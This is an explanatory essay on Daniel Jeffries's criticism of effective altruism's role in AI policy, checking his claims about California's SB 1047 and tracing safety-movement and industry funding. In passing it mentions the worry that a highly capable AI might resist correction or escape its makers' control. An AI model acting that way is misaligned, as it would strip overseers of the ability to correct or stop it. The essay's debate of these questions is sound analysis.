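# Daniel Jeffries's critique of effective altruism's influence on AI policy

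## What does Jeffries say effective altruism has done to AI policy?

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and entrepreneur who opposes much of the regulation that AI safety advocates have sought since 2023. He argues that a small movement, convinced that AI may exterminate humanity, is pressing governments to restrict powerful AI to a few supervised companies. He says the laws it wants would end the free sharing of AI models. He counts effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with roots in Oxford, among the forces behind this campaign. Other critics have made parts of the same argument, some in more detail.

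His career explains much of the emphasis. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, an essay from autumn 2023, Jeffries recalls that he began working with the free operating system Linux in 1998 and joined Red Hat, a company built on Linux, when it had about 1,400 employees. According to TWIML AI's profile, he also worked at Pachyderm, served as chief intelligence officer of Stability AI, and founded Kentauros AI, which he runs. Freethink's contributor page adds that he is managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group, and writes the newsletter *Future History*. He therefore knows open software firsthand, but he also has a stake in the dispute, since Stability AI made its name with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download.

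### The movement and the models

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces it to two small Oxford non-profits. Giving What We Can, created in 2009, helped people find the most effective charities and pledge a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours followed two years later with research on careers. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Toby Ord, Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took in both organisations, in February 2012. The movement presented itself to the public mainly through charity for the global poor. Part of it came to prioritise preventing human extinction, reasoning that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Open Philanthropy,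 a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a priority in 2016, as Techdirt notes. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The rationalist community overlaps with EA but began separately, around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong. Its members spread many of the early arguments about AI risk, especially that a system far more capable than humans might not share human aims and might resist correction. They often express their worry as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

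Jeffries disagrees with these groups about who may hold a copy of a model. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some companies keep them on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Jeffries and others usually call these models "open source", although a reader who commented on his essay pointed out that few of them come with the code and data used in training. The distinction matters for his comparison with Linux, because programmers can find flaws in Linux by reading it line by line, which they cannot do with a file of weights. Outside researchers can still run experiments on the weights, and Jeffries credits them with leading the work on how models function internally.

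Safety advocates such as the blogger Scott Alexander worry instead that nobody can permanently secure an open-weight model against terrorists or against the model itself going wrong, because it is by design outside central control. As his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains, the model's creator may train it not to hack, but a stranger who has downloaded the weights doesn't have to keep that restriction.

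### Four steps

No known essay by Jeffries is devoted to effective altruism, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX or the OpenAI board crisis. His argument has to be pieced together from the 2023 essay and a long message he posted on X on 26 May 2024 about the California bill SB 1047.

1. A small group believes that AI will probably kill everyone. In the 2023 essay Jeffries attributes a figure of 95% to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, and says that the number comes from nowhere. He describes the people who trade such figures as one faction of the researchers working on AI alignment, who are in turn a tiny fraction of AI researchers. In the 2024 post he puts the p(doom) of Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), at 80%. Jeffries states this step outright in both texts.

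2. Donors who share the belief pay for policy groups. This step is an inference. The 2023 essay has a single sentence on the subject, in which Jeffries mocks the "Ineffective Altruism movement", names FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as one of the people powering it, and says that it has "linked up with AI Doomsday cultists" against open-source AI. He identifies no grant and no recipient, and he does not mention Open Philanthropy. In the 2024 post he leaves out donors and effective altruism altogether.

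3. The groups bring bills to lawmakers in moderate language. Here the 2024 post carries nearly all the weight. The action fund affiliated with CAIS co-sponsored SB 1047, and Jeffries, after several hours of listening to Hendrycks, called him charming, measured and "incredibly dangerous". He reports that Hendrycks described a strategy of working with policymakers at the grassroots. He then accuses him of knowingly misrepresenting what the bill would do to open models.

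4. The laws would concentrate AI in a few supervised companies. In 2023 Jeffries warned against licences for AI laboratories and against a future in which people could reach powerful models only through corporate gatekeepers. In 2024 he applied the warning to SB 1047, which he read as a de facto ban on advanced open models. He makes this claim directly in both texts.

The missing evidence about donors comes from other critics, though Jeffries may well agree with them. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discussed an October 2023 Politico investigation into a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington, centred on Open Philanthropy. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes well-funded movements that lobby for regulation and whose members hold key posts in the American and British governments.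 In Air Street Press's *The case for open source AI* (February 2024), investors similarly accused well-funded safety groups of lobbying to ban open models.

People who have nothing to do with philanthropy also feature prominently in Jeffries's account. In the 2023 essay, the enemies of open-source AI include "legal moat makers", executives who want rules that their smaller competitors cannot meet. His example is the founder of Inflection AI, who according to Jeffries had 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and wanted to outlaw high-end open-source work. The essay thus describes a coalition in which large companies stand to benefit from the fear that believers spread, which makes it harder to say how much of any law is the work of effective altruists. Jeremy Malcolm (2023), replying on the mailing list nettime on 31 October, thanked Jeffries but thought he had left out one of the biggest obstacles,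 disgust at AI-made sexual images of children. Malcolm reported that fifty American attorneys general and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had called for bans on open-source AI for that reason, which does not depend on any theory about extinction.

### Why he rejects the fear

Jeffries's case against the movement depends on the fear of an AI apocalypse being baseless, and he spends more of the 2023 essay on this point than on money. He says that estimates of p(doom) rest on no formula or statistical model, and he ranks them with guesses about an alien invasion. He adds that arguments for an AI apocalypse fall into the Münchhausen trilemma, the philosophical problem that every chain of justification ends in an unproven assumption, runs in a circle or goes back forever. He concludes that nobody is obliged to answer these arguments on their merits.

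Jeffries is right that the numbers are personal judgements, but this does not show that the risk is small, since a danger with no precedent would have no statistics either. The trilemma applies to every belief, including his own, so it does not count against this one in particular. A critic on nettime who signs as lynx (2023) made nearly this point on 8 November, calling opposition to AI just as questionable as undisputed support for open source. Jeffries also relies on estimates himself when he calls AI a risk worth taking and compares it with driving, where he puts the lifetime chance of death at 1 in 93. That comparison assumes that the danger from AI is tolerably small, which is the point in dispute. Drivers also accept the risk mostly for themselves and those near them.

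His positive argument is stronger. He says people discover how a technology goes wrong by using it. OpenAI, for example, feared that its model GPT-3 would produce political disinformation, but found that the most common abuse was advertising spam. He distrusts secrecy as a safeguard because cryptographers publish their best algorithms so that others can attack them, while the credit agency Equifax leaked the records of, by his count, half of the United States and still holds its position. An organisation that deserves trust today may also have different people in charge tomorrow. These are reasons not to entrust AI to a few organisations. But the OpenAI example supports releasing products more than it supports releasing weights. OpenAI ran its models on its own servers, so it could correct them after each embarrassment, as Jeffries describes for ChatGPT. A developer cannot recall weights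 that thousands of people have copied.

Jeffries accepts some regulation, such as a higher standard of risk assessment for makers of self-driving cars. But he objects when European legislators put social media algorithms in the same high-risk class as those cars.

### From open source to technophobia

Jeffries's accusation changes between the two main texts. In 2023 he described most opponents of open-source AI as "well intentioned extremists", wrong and dangerous but sincere, and complained of how loud they were. He also called AI fear "a con job" and wrote of regulatory capture disguised as safety, but he attributed this deception chiefly to companies. By May 2024 he was accusing a safety advocate, Hendrycks, of deception. The charge was narrow, since Jeffries wrote that Hendrycks was good at masking his intentions "unlike other folks in the AI safety space", implying that the rest of the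 field is fairly open about what it wants. He also credited Hendrycks with doubting that an AI would suddenly improve itself out of human control.

Jeffries has a broader target in the titles and openings of his later essays. Reletter's listing of *Future History* has three relevant essays from roughly 2025. In "American Decel" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down), he opens by asking what happened to the promised flying cars and moon colonies. In "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine", he first imagines a 2025 with supersonic travel and no climate crisis, and he blames "Luddite policies" in the subtitle. "If We Build It, Everyone Lives" reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and begins with a criticism of people who see a miracle "and call it a monster". None of these openings mention effective altruism. In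 a series for Freethink, he likewise writes about technophobia and about activists in general, who in his view publicise the predicted harms of a technology and ignore what people lose by going without it.

Jeffries has been consistently hostile to policy made out of fear. His only explicit attack on effective altruism is still one sentence from 2023, which is too little to show whether his view of it has changed.

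### Influence, concealment and harm

Jeffries claims that effective altruism has great influence over AI policy, that its advocates hide their aims, and that the policies they favour are harmful. These claims need different evidence, but he tends not to separate them. In the 2024 post, he moves within a few paragraphs from Hendrycks's p(doom) to the bill's alleged secret purpose and then to its effects.

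A movement's influence can be measured by its grants, staff and votes. If Palladium is right that effective altruism has placed its people throughout two governments, the movement has skill and money, and its reach may be a problem for democratic accountability, but its views could still be correct. The critic lynx gave the example of seat belts, saying that many drivers called the policymakers behind them extremists. lynx also objected to the idea of a conspiracy among "the folks in power", who are too numerous to keep a plot together but may share an interest. People with shared beliefs can likewise pursue a common programme without hiding anything.

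Proving concealment requires showing that advocates intend something different from what they tell the public. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, makes this charge against a group it ties to Coefficient Giving. It says the group presents itself as a movement of everyday people but kept quiet about plans for a lobbying arm. Jeffries instead infers a hidden motive from Hendrycks's known belief that extinction is likely and from the text of a public bill. Someone with that belief has a reason to restrict open models, but he might also want a rule limited to the most dangerous ones, so the belief alone doesn't show which he intends. Others in the field are candid. Alexander, who jokingly calls his own circle "our conspiracy", grants that supporters of open weights make "a reasonable inference" when they suspect it of opposing them, and then gives the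 reasons for that opposition. Such candour weakens the charge of concealment, but whether advocates are open about their aims doesn't determine whether their policies are wise.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, argues without reference to anyone's motives that regulation in the name of safety could do harm. It argues that such regulation could create large differences in power, which have led to violence and subservience in the past, and that broad access would let more people help to find and counter threats. The essay favours rules for high-risk applications of AI instead. If this reasoning holds, licensing would be a mistake even if every advocate of it were honest and unpaid. But the strength of the argument depends on how dangerous the models are. Someone who puts p(doom) at 80% can accept everything Jeffries says about the value of open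 software and still think losing it at the frontier is justified, and no discovery about donors or drafting would show that person to be wrong.

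## Was SB 1047 written to end open-source AI?

SB 1047 is the only bill Jeffries attacked in enough detail for a reader to check his accusation against the text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May. Five days later, Jeffries said the bill was meant to reserve advanced AI for a few companies under a special agency, "destroy open source AI", and keep model makers liable for life for other people's misuse of their models. He called Hendrycks's assurances to open-source developers "an outright fabrication".

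Jeffries's argument depends on two clauses. The first required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model large enough to fall under the bill, "including all copies and derivative models". A derivative model is a copy or modified version of an existing model, usually made by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Jeffries argued that this clause amounted to a de facto ban, since no developer can switch off downloaded copies. The second clause treated a model as having a hazardous capability even if that capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Jeffries took this to mean that the developer would be liable for whatever a stranger turned the model into.

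### The clauses in context

Jeffries quoted the bill accurately. Both passages appear in the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) and in the 16 May version, which was current when he wrote.

The shutdown clause applied to copies "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other private body, so the clause could cover copies on the developer's own computers or on everybody's. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, admitted in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that this was "a little ambiguous". He reported that the magazine Asterisk had asked Wiener's office, which confirmed that the clause meant only the developer's own computers. The wording alone therefore allowed Jeffries's broader reading, but the bill's author rejected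 it.

Jeffries also left out an exemption from the shutdown requirement for developers who could reasonably exclude the possibility that their model had a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities covered help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage, and autonomous crimes by a model on the same scale. The clause on fine-tuning was part of this definition. It specified what developers had to test for before claiming the exemption and did not by itself make anyone liable.

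Jeffries relied on the wrong clause, but his conclusion was partly correct because other parts of the bill came closer to what he feared. Before releasing a model that had no exemption, the developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing critical harm with the model "or a derivative model". The developer also had to hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.

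His case against Hendrycks's infographic is similarly mixed. Hendrycks had pointed to a new advisory council as a protection for open source. Jeffries was right that the council had no power, since it could only issue guidelines and advise on matters such as tax credits. Hendrycks had also claimed that the bill protected fine-tunes. This was largely true for the people who made them, because most duties fell on the original developer. For the same reason, it did not reassure a company deciding whether to publish its weights. Both claims were weak reassurance, but neither was plainly false, and Hendrycks may well have believed them.

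### From May to August

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the bill went through twelve versions. Three of them matter most here.

| | 16 May | 5 June | Late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | As in June, plus fine-tunes of covered models that take at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million |
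| Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Those held by "a person" | Its own, with an exception for standard licences | Those it controls |
| Fine-tunes the original developer answered for | All, whatever their size | Those using up to 25% of the original computing power | Those below either the computing or the cost threshold |

Wiener amended the bill ten days after Jeffries's post. The June text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that people received under a licence open to anyone. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links this exclusion to open-source supporters' worry that only closed models could comply.

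Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But it doubted whether a developer could answer for other people's fine-tunes. Under the bill's threshold at the time, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 had learned from 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI's guidance implied that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. A developer would therefore have to answer for a vast range of modifications it had never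 seen. The committee supported the bill anyway and left regulators to adjust the threshold from 2027.

The same committee moved the bill closer to Jeffries's picture of companies under a special agency. Under the May version, developers would have certified their own compliance to a new Frontier Model Division and would not have needed a licence. The committee wanted developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model. By late August, annual audits by outside firms had replaced the Division and the certificate. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, would approve regulations and guidance.

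Read literally, the August text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), counts a small fine-tune as a derivative only if it costs more than $10 million, which would exclude cheaper ones. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz instead reads the bill as making the original developer responsible for any fine-tune that costs less than that. The table follows his reading because it fits the rest of the bill better.

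### A stranger's fine-tune

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A stranger spends $100,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's safety training, then uses the altered model to attack a power grid and does $600 million of damage.

Under the May text, the company could have claimed the exemption only if it had reasonably excluded the chance that expert fine-tuning would bring out such an ability. Otherwise it would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place against misuse of derivatives, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. If it failed to do so, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation, plus damages for the victims. The attack alone would not have made the company liable. The size of the stranger's budget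 would not have excused the company either, because even a $100 million fine-tune counted as a derivative.

The June text changes little in this case. The company would not have had to shut down the stranger's copy, and the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million. The company would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the fine-tuning used more than 5 × 10^25 operations.

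By August the bill would have required the company to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. The company would also have had to publish a safety plan, redacted where necessary, and test for the risks of later modification. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company broke the law and that its model caused or materially enabled the attack. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere would not have counted. The penalty could again have reached $20 million, but damages could have been far higher. The company would have had a good defence if it had tested similar fine-tuning and found that the model gave attackers no real help.

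The August version also ruled out civil penalties against developers unless there was actual harm or an imminent threat, as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) points out. A court could still order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before it caused any harm.

This weighs more heavily on open developers, who cannot recall a model and so have to judge the risk correctly in advance, but none of it is a ban. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and the August text voided contract terms waiving liability under the bill. Jeffries's third charge therefore has some basis, although "any misuse" is an exaggeration, since the bill concerned only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

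### Who was behind it

Critics see Hendrycks as central to the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed it from the beginning, calls him its "intellectual force" in *SB 1047 is Amended*. Supporters do not really dispute that safety advocates shaped the bill. Alexander guessed that the people who wrote existing safety tests for AI models had probably helped write it too.

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they backed it from outside the legislature. One was the action fund of CAIS, a non-profit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and another was Encode Justice, a youth movement. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive group that wants the public to share in the gains from AI. It contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Supporters describe the bill as a deal that combined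 what these groups wanted. According to the New York Times, Wiener had attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers and activists discussed the technology.

By June the bill's supporters included safety organisations such as Redwood Research, as well as the state council of a large service workers' union and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Jeffries is right that believers in catastrophic risk were heavily involved, but their allies had other reasons for joining, which makes it harder to read a single hidden purpose into the bill.

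### Objections without a plot

Mowshowitz responded to the charge of a ban by saying that open-source advocates had the shutdown rule backwards. The rule gave developers of open models a special exemption from shutting down copies they could not reach. This worried him because it would leave nobody able to stop a dangerous open model. He also argued that a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe would already face a ruinous lawsuit under existing law, and that the bill mainly added transparency. Wiener presented the bill as guardrails for "the largest, most powerful AI systems" and offered CalCompute as help for those who could not afford to build them.

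Mowshowitz's comparison with existing law is fair, but it leaves uncertain what a court would consider reasonable for an open model. Ball raised this problem with the August version. The bill required developers to take reasonable care over other people's fine-tunes, but it gave no guidance on how to weigh safeguards against the harm they might do to the model's quality. He feared this would come close to strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm however careful it has been. He also expected the required annual assessment of remaining risks to become an admission that open models are less secure, which officials could later use against them.

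Business groups had similar complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that developers might have to pay for uses "over which they have no control". Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, had opposed rules on models in his 2023 fast.ai essay, before the bill existed. One can make any of these objections without accusing anyone of lying.

Jeffries eventually joined a campaign that made its case in these terms, as one of 228 listed signatories of an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The letter warned that the bill would stifle open-source development, but it attributed the damage to "unintended consequences", whereas in May Jeffries had called the deception "100% intentional". In his own message to the governor, Jeffries complained of an "innovation crushing bill" and of California becoming like Europe, but he did not mention Hendrycks.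 Another signatory, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, argued that a reasonable-care standard would push every developer to copy its competitors' precautions, because anything new would carry legal risk.

Some signatories alleged a different plot, that large AI companies wanted the law to keep out smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with that theory.

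### What a high p(doom) proves

Hendrycks's p(doom) gave him a reason to oppose open frontier models, but nearly as much reason to fear closed ones, which might also escape their makers' control. The bill allowed developers to train and release both kinds after testing. The amendments also count against Jeffries, because a sponsor who wanted to end open release had little reason to accept an exception for open licences. But the sponsors may have accepted it to get the bill through the Assembly, so it doesn't prove what they originally wanted.

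The bill's supporters provide better evidence of its direction. Alexander granted that once models can help build nuclear weapons or cause disasters by hacking, companies could no longer release them openly unless someone invents a way to stop users from undoing the safety training. He thought this sounded good. Ball, who opposed the bill, saw the same direction and called it "a kind of purgatory for open models." He wished its supporters were more transparent about where it was heading, but he believed them when they called it the bare minimum.

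The evidence best supports the view that SB 1047's authors meant to stop the open release of sufficiently dangerous models and accepted that this might one day include every frontier model. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly models acquire dangerous abilities and whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning. Jeffries regards the danger as a fantasy, so limiting the restriction to dangerous models looks to him like a pretext.

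### The veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). He shared the worry about innovation but did not adopt Jeffries's argument. His main complaint was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Supporters of the bill thought his reasoning insincere, since hardly anyone had opposed it for being too narrow, and blamed the veto on lobbying by investors close to him.

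Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force in California since January 2026. It kept the published safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown capability, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the duty of care over derivatives, the provisions that had most alarmed open-source developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, the same period as in SB 1047, and that fines for a first violation are capped at $1 million. Illinois brought back the vetoed bill's independent audits. Its SB 315 will require them annually from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

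Developers still release large open-weight models. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, and The Rundown AI reported that Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. These releases show that open models can coexist with a transparency law such as SB 53, but not whether companies would have taken the same risk under SB 1047, which would have made them liable for what strangers do to a model.

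## How much of AI policy work does effective altruist money pay for?

Jeffries names no grant in either of his main texts, but others have traced the funding in detail and found that one couple's fortune supports many of the American groups working on catastrophic AI risk. The share of all AI policy work it pays for is harder to estimate, because some grants are private, the published totals combine policy with research, and AI companies now also spend heavily on politics.

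### From a fortune to a Senate office

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff choose projects and recommend that the foundation and other donors fund them. Non-profits use the grants to hire people, who may then advise a legislator, write the research that legislators read, or sponsor a bill. The donors have less control at each step, because each organisation makes its own choices.

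Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how effective altruist money pays for policy staff through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as a 1970 law allows. By autumn 2023, the three senators on whom Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies working on advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

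An office with few technical staff thus gets a specialist for free, and the specialist can explain the subject to legislators and help write their bills. Open Philanthropy's web page listed both tasks. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the board that oversees congressional ethics investigations, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from.

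Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to specific offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

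An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 weakens the denial a little. It said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it did not expect any particular worldview. A fellowship can attract people who share its funder's views without screening for them. The senators' offices insisted that senators made the decisions, and one said its fellow had little to do with AI. Politico showed that the network had access, but did not identify any clause that a fellow put into a bill for a funder's benefit.

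The same investigation describes an episode closer to what Jeffries suspects. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked recipients to keep the document and its attribution "off the public internet". Open Philanthropy had given RAND a grant that month for work on AI risk. RAND's spokesman said that the plan was unfinished and that no funder could influence RAND's conclusions. This was private lobbying for the kind of licence Jeffries had warned against, but it had little effect. By May 2025 Blumenthal and his Republican partner, Josh Hawley, had not turned their licensing framework into a bill.

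Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to effective altruism, reported that CAIS set up its lobbying arm "partially" because Wiener, a California legislator, had contacted it. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* attributes the movement's early influence to legislators turning to its groups because nobody else showed up. Zwetsloot said much the same of Washington. He hoped Congress would one day have enough experts of its own to make fellowships unnecessary, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

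### What the grants add up to

The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants to the organisations in this dispute.

| Recipient | Amount and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 | Technology policy think tank |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 | AI safety |
| RAND | $5.5 million and $10 million in 2023 | AI risk; biosecurity |
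| CAIS | $5,160,000 in November 2022; $4,025,729 in April 2023; $1,866,559 in October 2023 | General support |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | First group of fellows |

The figures for the three CAIS grants come from Open Philanthropy's own database, beginning with *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). The grants total just over $11 million, slightly more than the roughly $10 million Pirate Wires reported in 2024. Open Philanthropy (2023) described the last one as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. It had therefore arranged, some months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, to stop supporting CAIS, although its money probably still covered some of CAIS's expenses while the legislature debated the bill.

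CAIS also had other backers. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles tax filings, lists income in 2024 of about $1 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $333,333 from OpenAI's non-profit foundation for safety research. OpenAI opposed the bill that CAIS's lobbying arm was sponsoring that year, which suggests that a grant of that size does not always secure the recipient's agreement.

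CSET received almost nine times as much as CAIS, and when Politico investigated, nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy. A spokeswoman said CSET had full control of its research and some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. But a think tank with one dominant donor has an obvious reason to stay fairly close to that donor's interests.

The recent totals are much larger, but they are a poorer measure of spending on policy because they include research funding, which may eventually affect laws but doesn't pay for lobbying. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and that its giving has since grown substantially. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, counted $336 million from Open Philanthropy for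 research on AI safety and alignment by September 2025.

Critics often quote even larger figures. Pirate Wires says six grant-makers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, puts the spending of a donor network centred on Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more pledged. The New York Post used these figures in an article about "doomers", which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. The Bull Moose Project counted $611 million for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Some of that went to Democratic candidates, whom a donor may support for reasons unrelated to AI.

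### The donors and their limits

Levine told Politico that many of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Around the end of 2024, a member of its AI governance team acknowledged that Good Ventures, its main funder, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The team sent such projects to other donors, and said it was short of promising proposals rather than money.

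The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) should have been a favourite of these donors if they simply wanted strict laws. It opened in June 2023 to lobby Congress openly for binding rules. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, but that Washington etiquette prevented him from naming them. None of those drafts became law.

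In May 2025, Green-Lowe announced that CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Scott Alexander had all declined to help. Some of those he approached preferred other projects, and some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety. Green-Lowe, who had been an effective altruist for 15 years, believed the movement spent too much on research and too little on advocacy.

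The donors may have had doubts about CAIP in particular, as some readers of his appeal suspected. Still, they do not fund every group that shares their fears and wants tough laws. The episode also supports the critics in one respect. CAIP lost more than half its funding within a year because a small circle of donors had become less enthusiastic about it, and it had no comparable source of money.

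### The companies' money

By the time Politico investigated Horizon in 2023, effective altruist donors had been building expertise in Washington for years. The AI industry has since overtaken them in election spending. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched Leading the Future, a network of related non-profits and super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, it started with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* predicted that it would be the biggest source of cash in those elections.

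The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* reports that the network had $140 million by May 2026, most of it unspent. Unspent money still matters because any legislator considering a strict bill knows that it could pay for a campaign against them. The article also reports that technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a record. Much of that lobbying presumably concerned taxes, competition and other matters besides AI.

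On the other side, the article reports that Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation, spent $602,208 supporting Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave the group $20 million, a seventh of Leading the Future's funds. The largest known contribution to election work for AI safety thus came from an AI company, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Anthropic received early investment from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors.

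These sums are not directly comparable, because a grant to CSET pays for years of research and for training people who later enter government, while a super PAC buys advertisements before an election. But anyone who considers $11 million for CAIS enough to taint a California bill must also consider $140 million for the bill's natural opponents significant.

### What a payroll proves

Jeffries is open to the same suspicion, because his company and industry group may gain from freely available models. Garry Tan heads Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and according to Fortune (2024) he criticized a list of SB 1047's supporters with ties to effective altruism. Hendrycks also had a commercial interest. Pirate Wires revealed that he had co-founded Gray Swan, whose safety tools might have helped developers comply with the bill. He later gave up his stake.

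Such interests are good reasons to check what someone says, but they rarely show that money changed the person's mind, because funders look for people who already agree with them. Hendrycks would probably fear AI without a grant, and Jeffries was devoted to open software long before he had an AI company. Funding gives people with some views a staff, an office and a place at a hearing that people with other views don't get.

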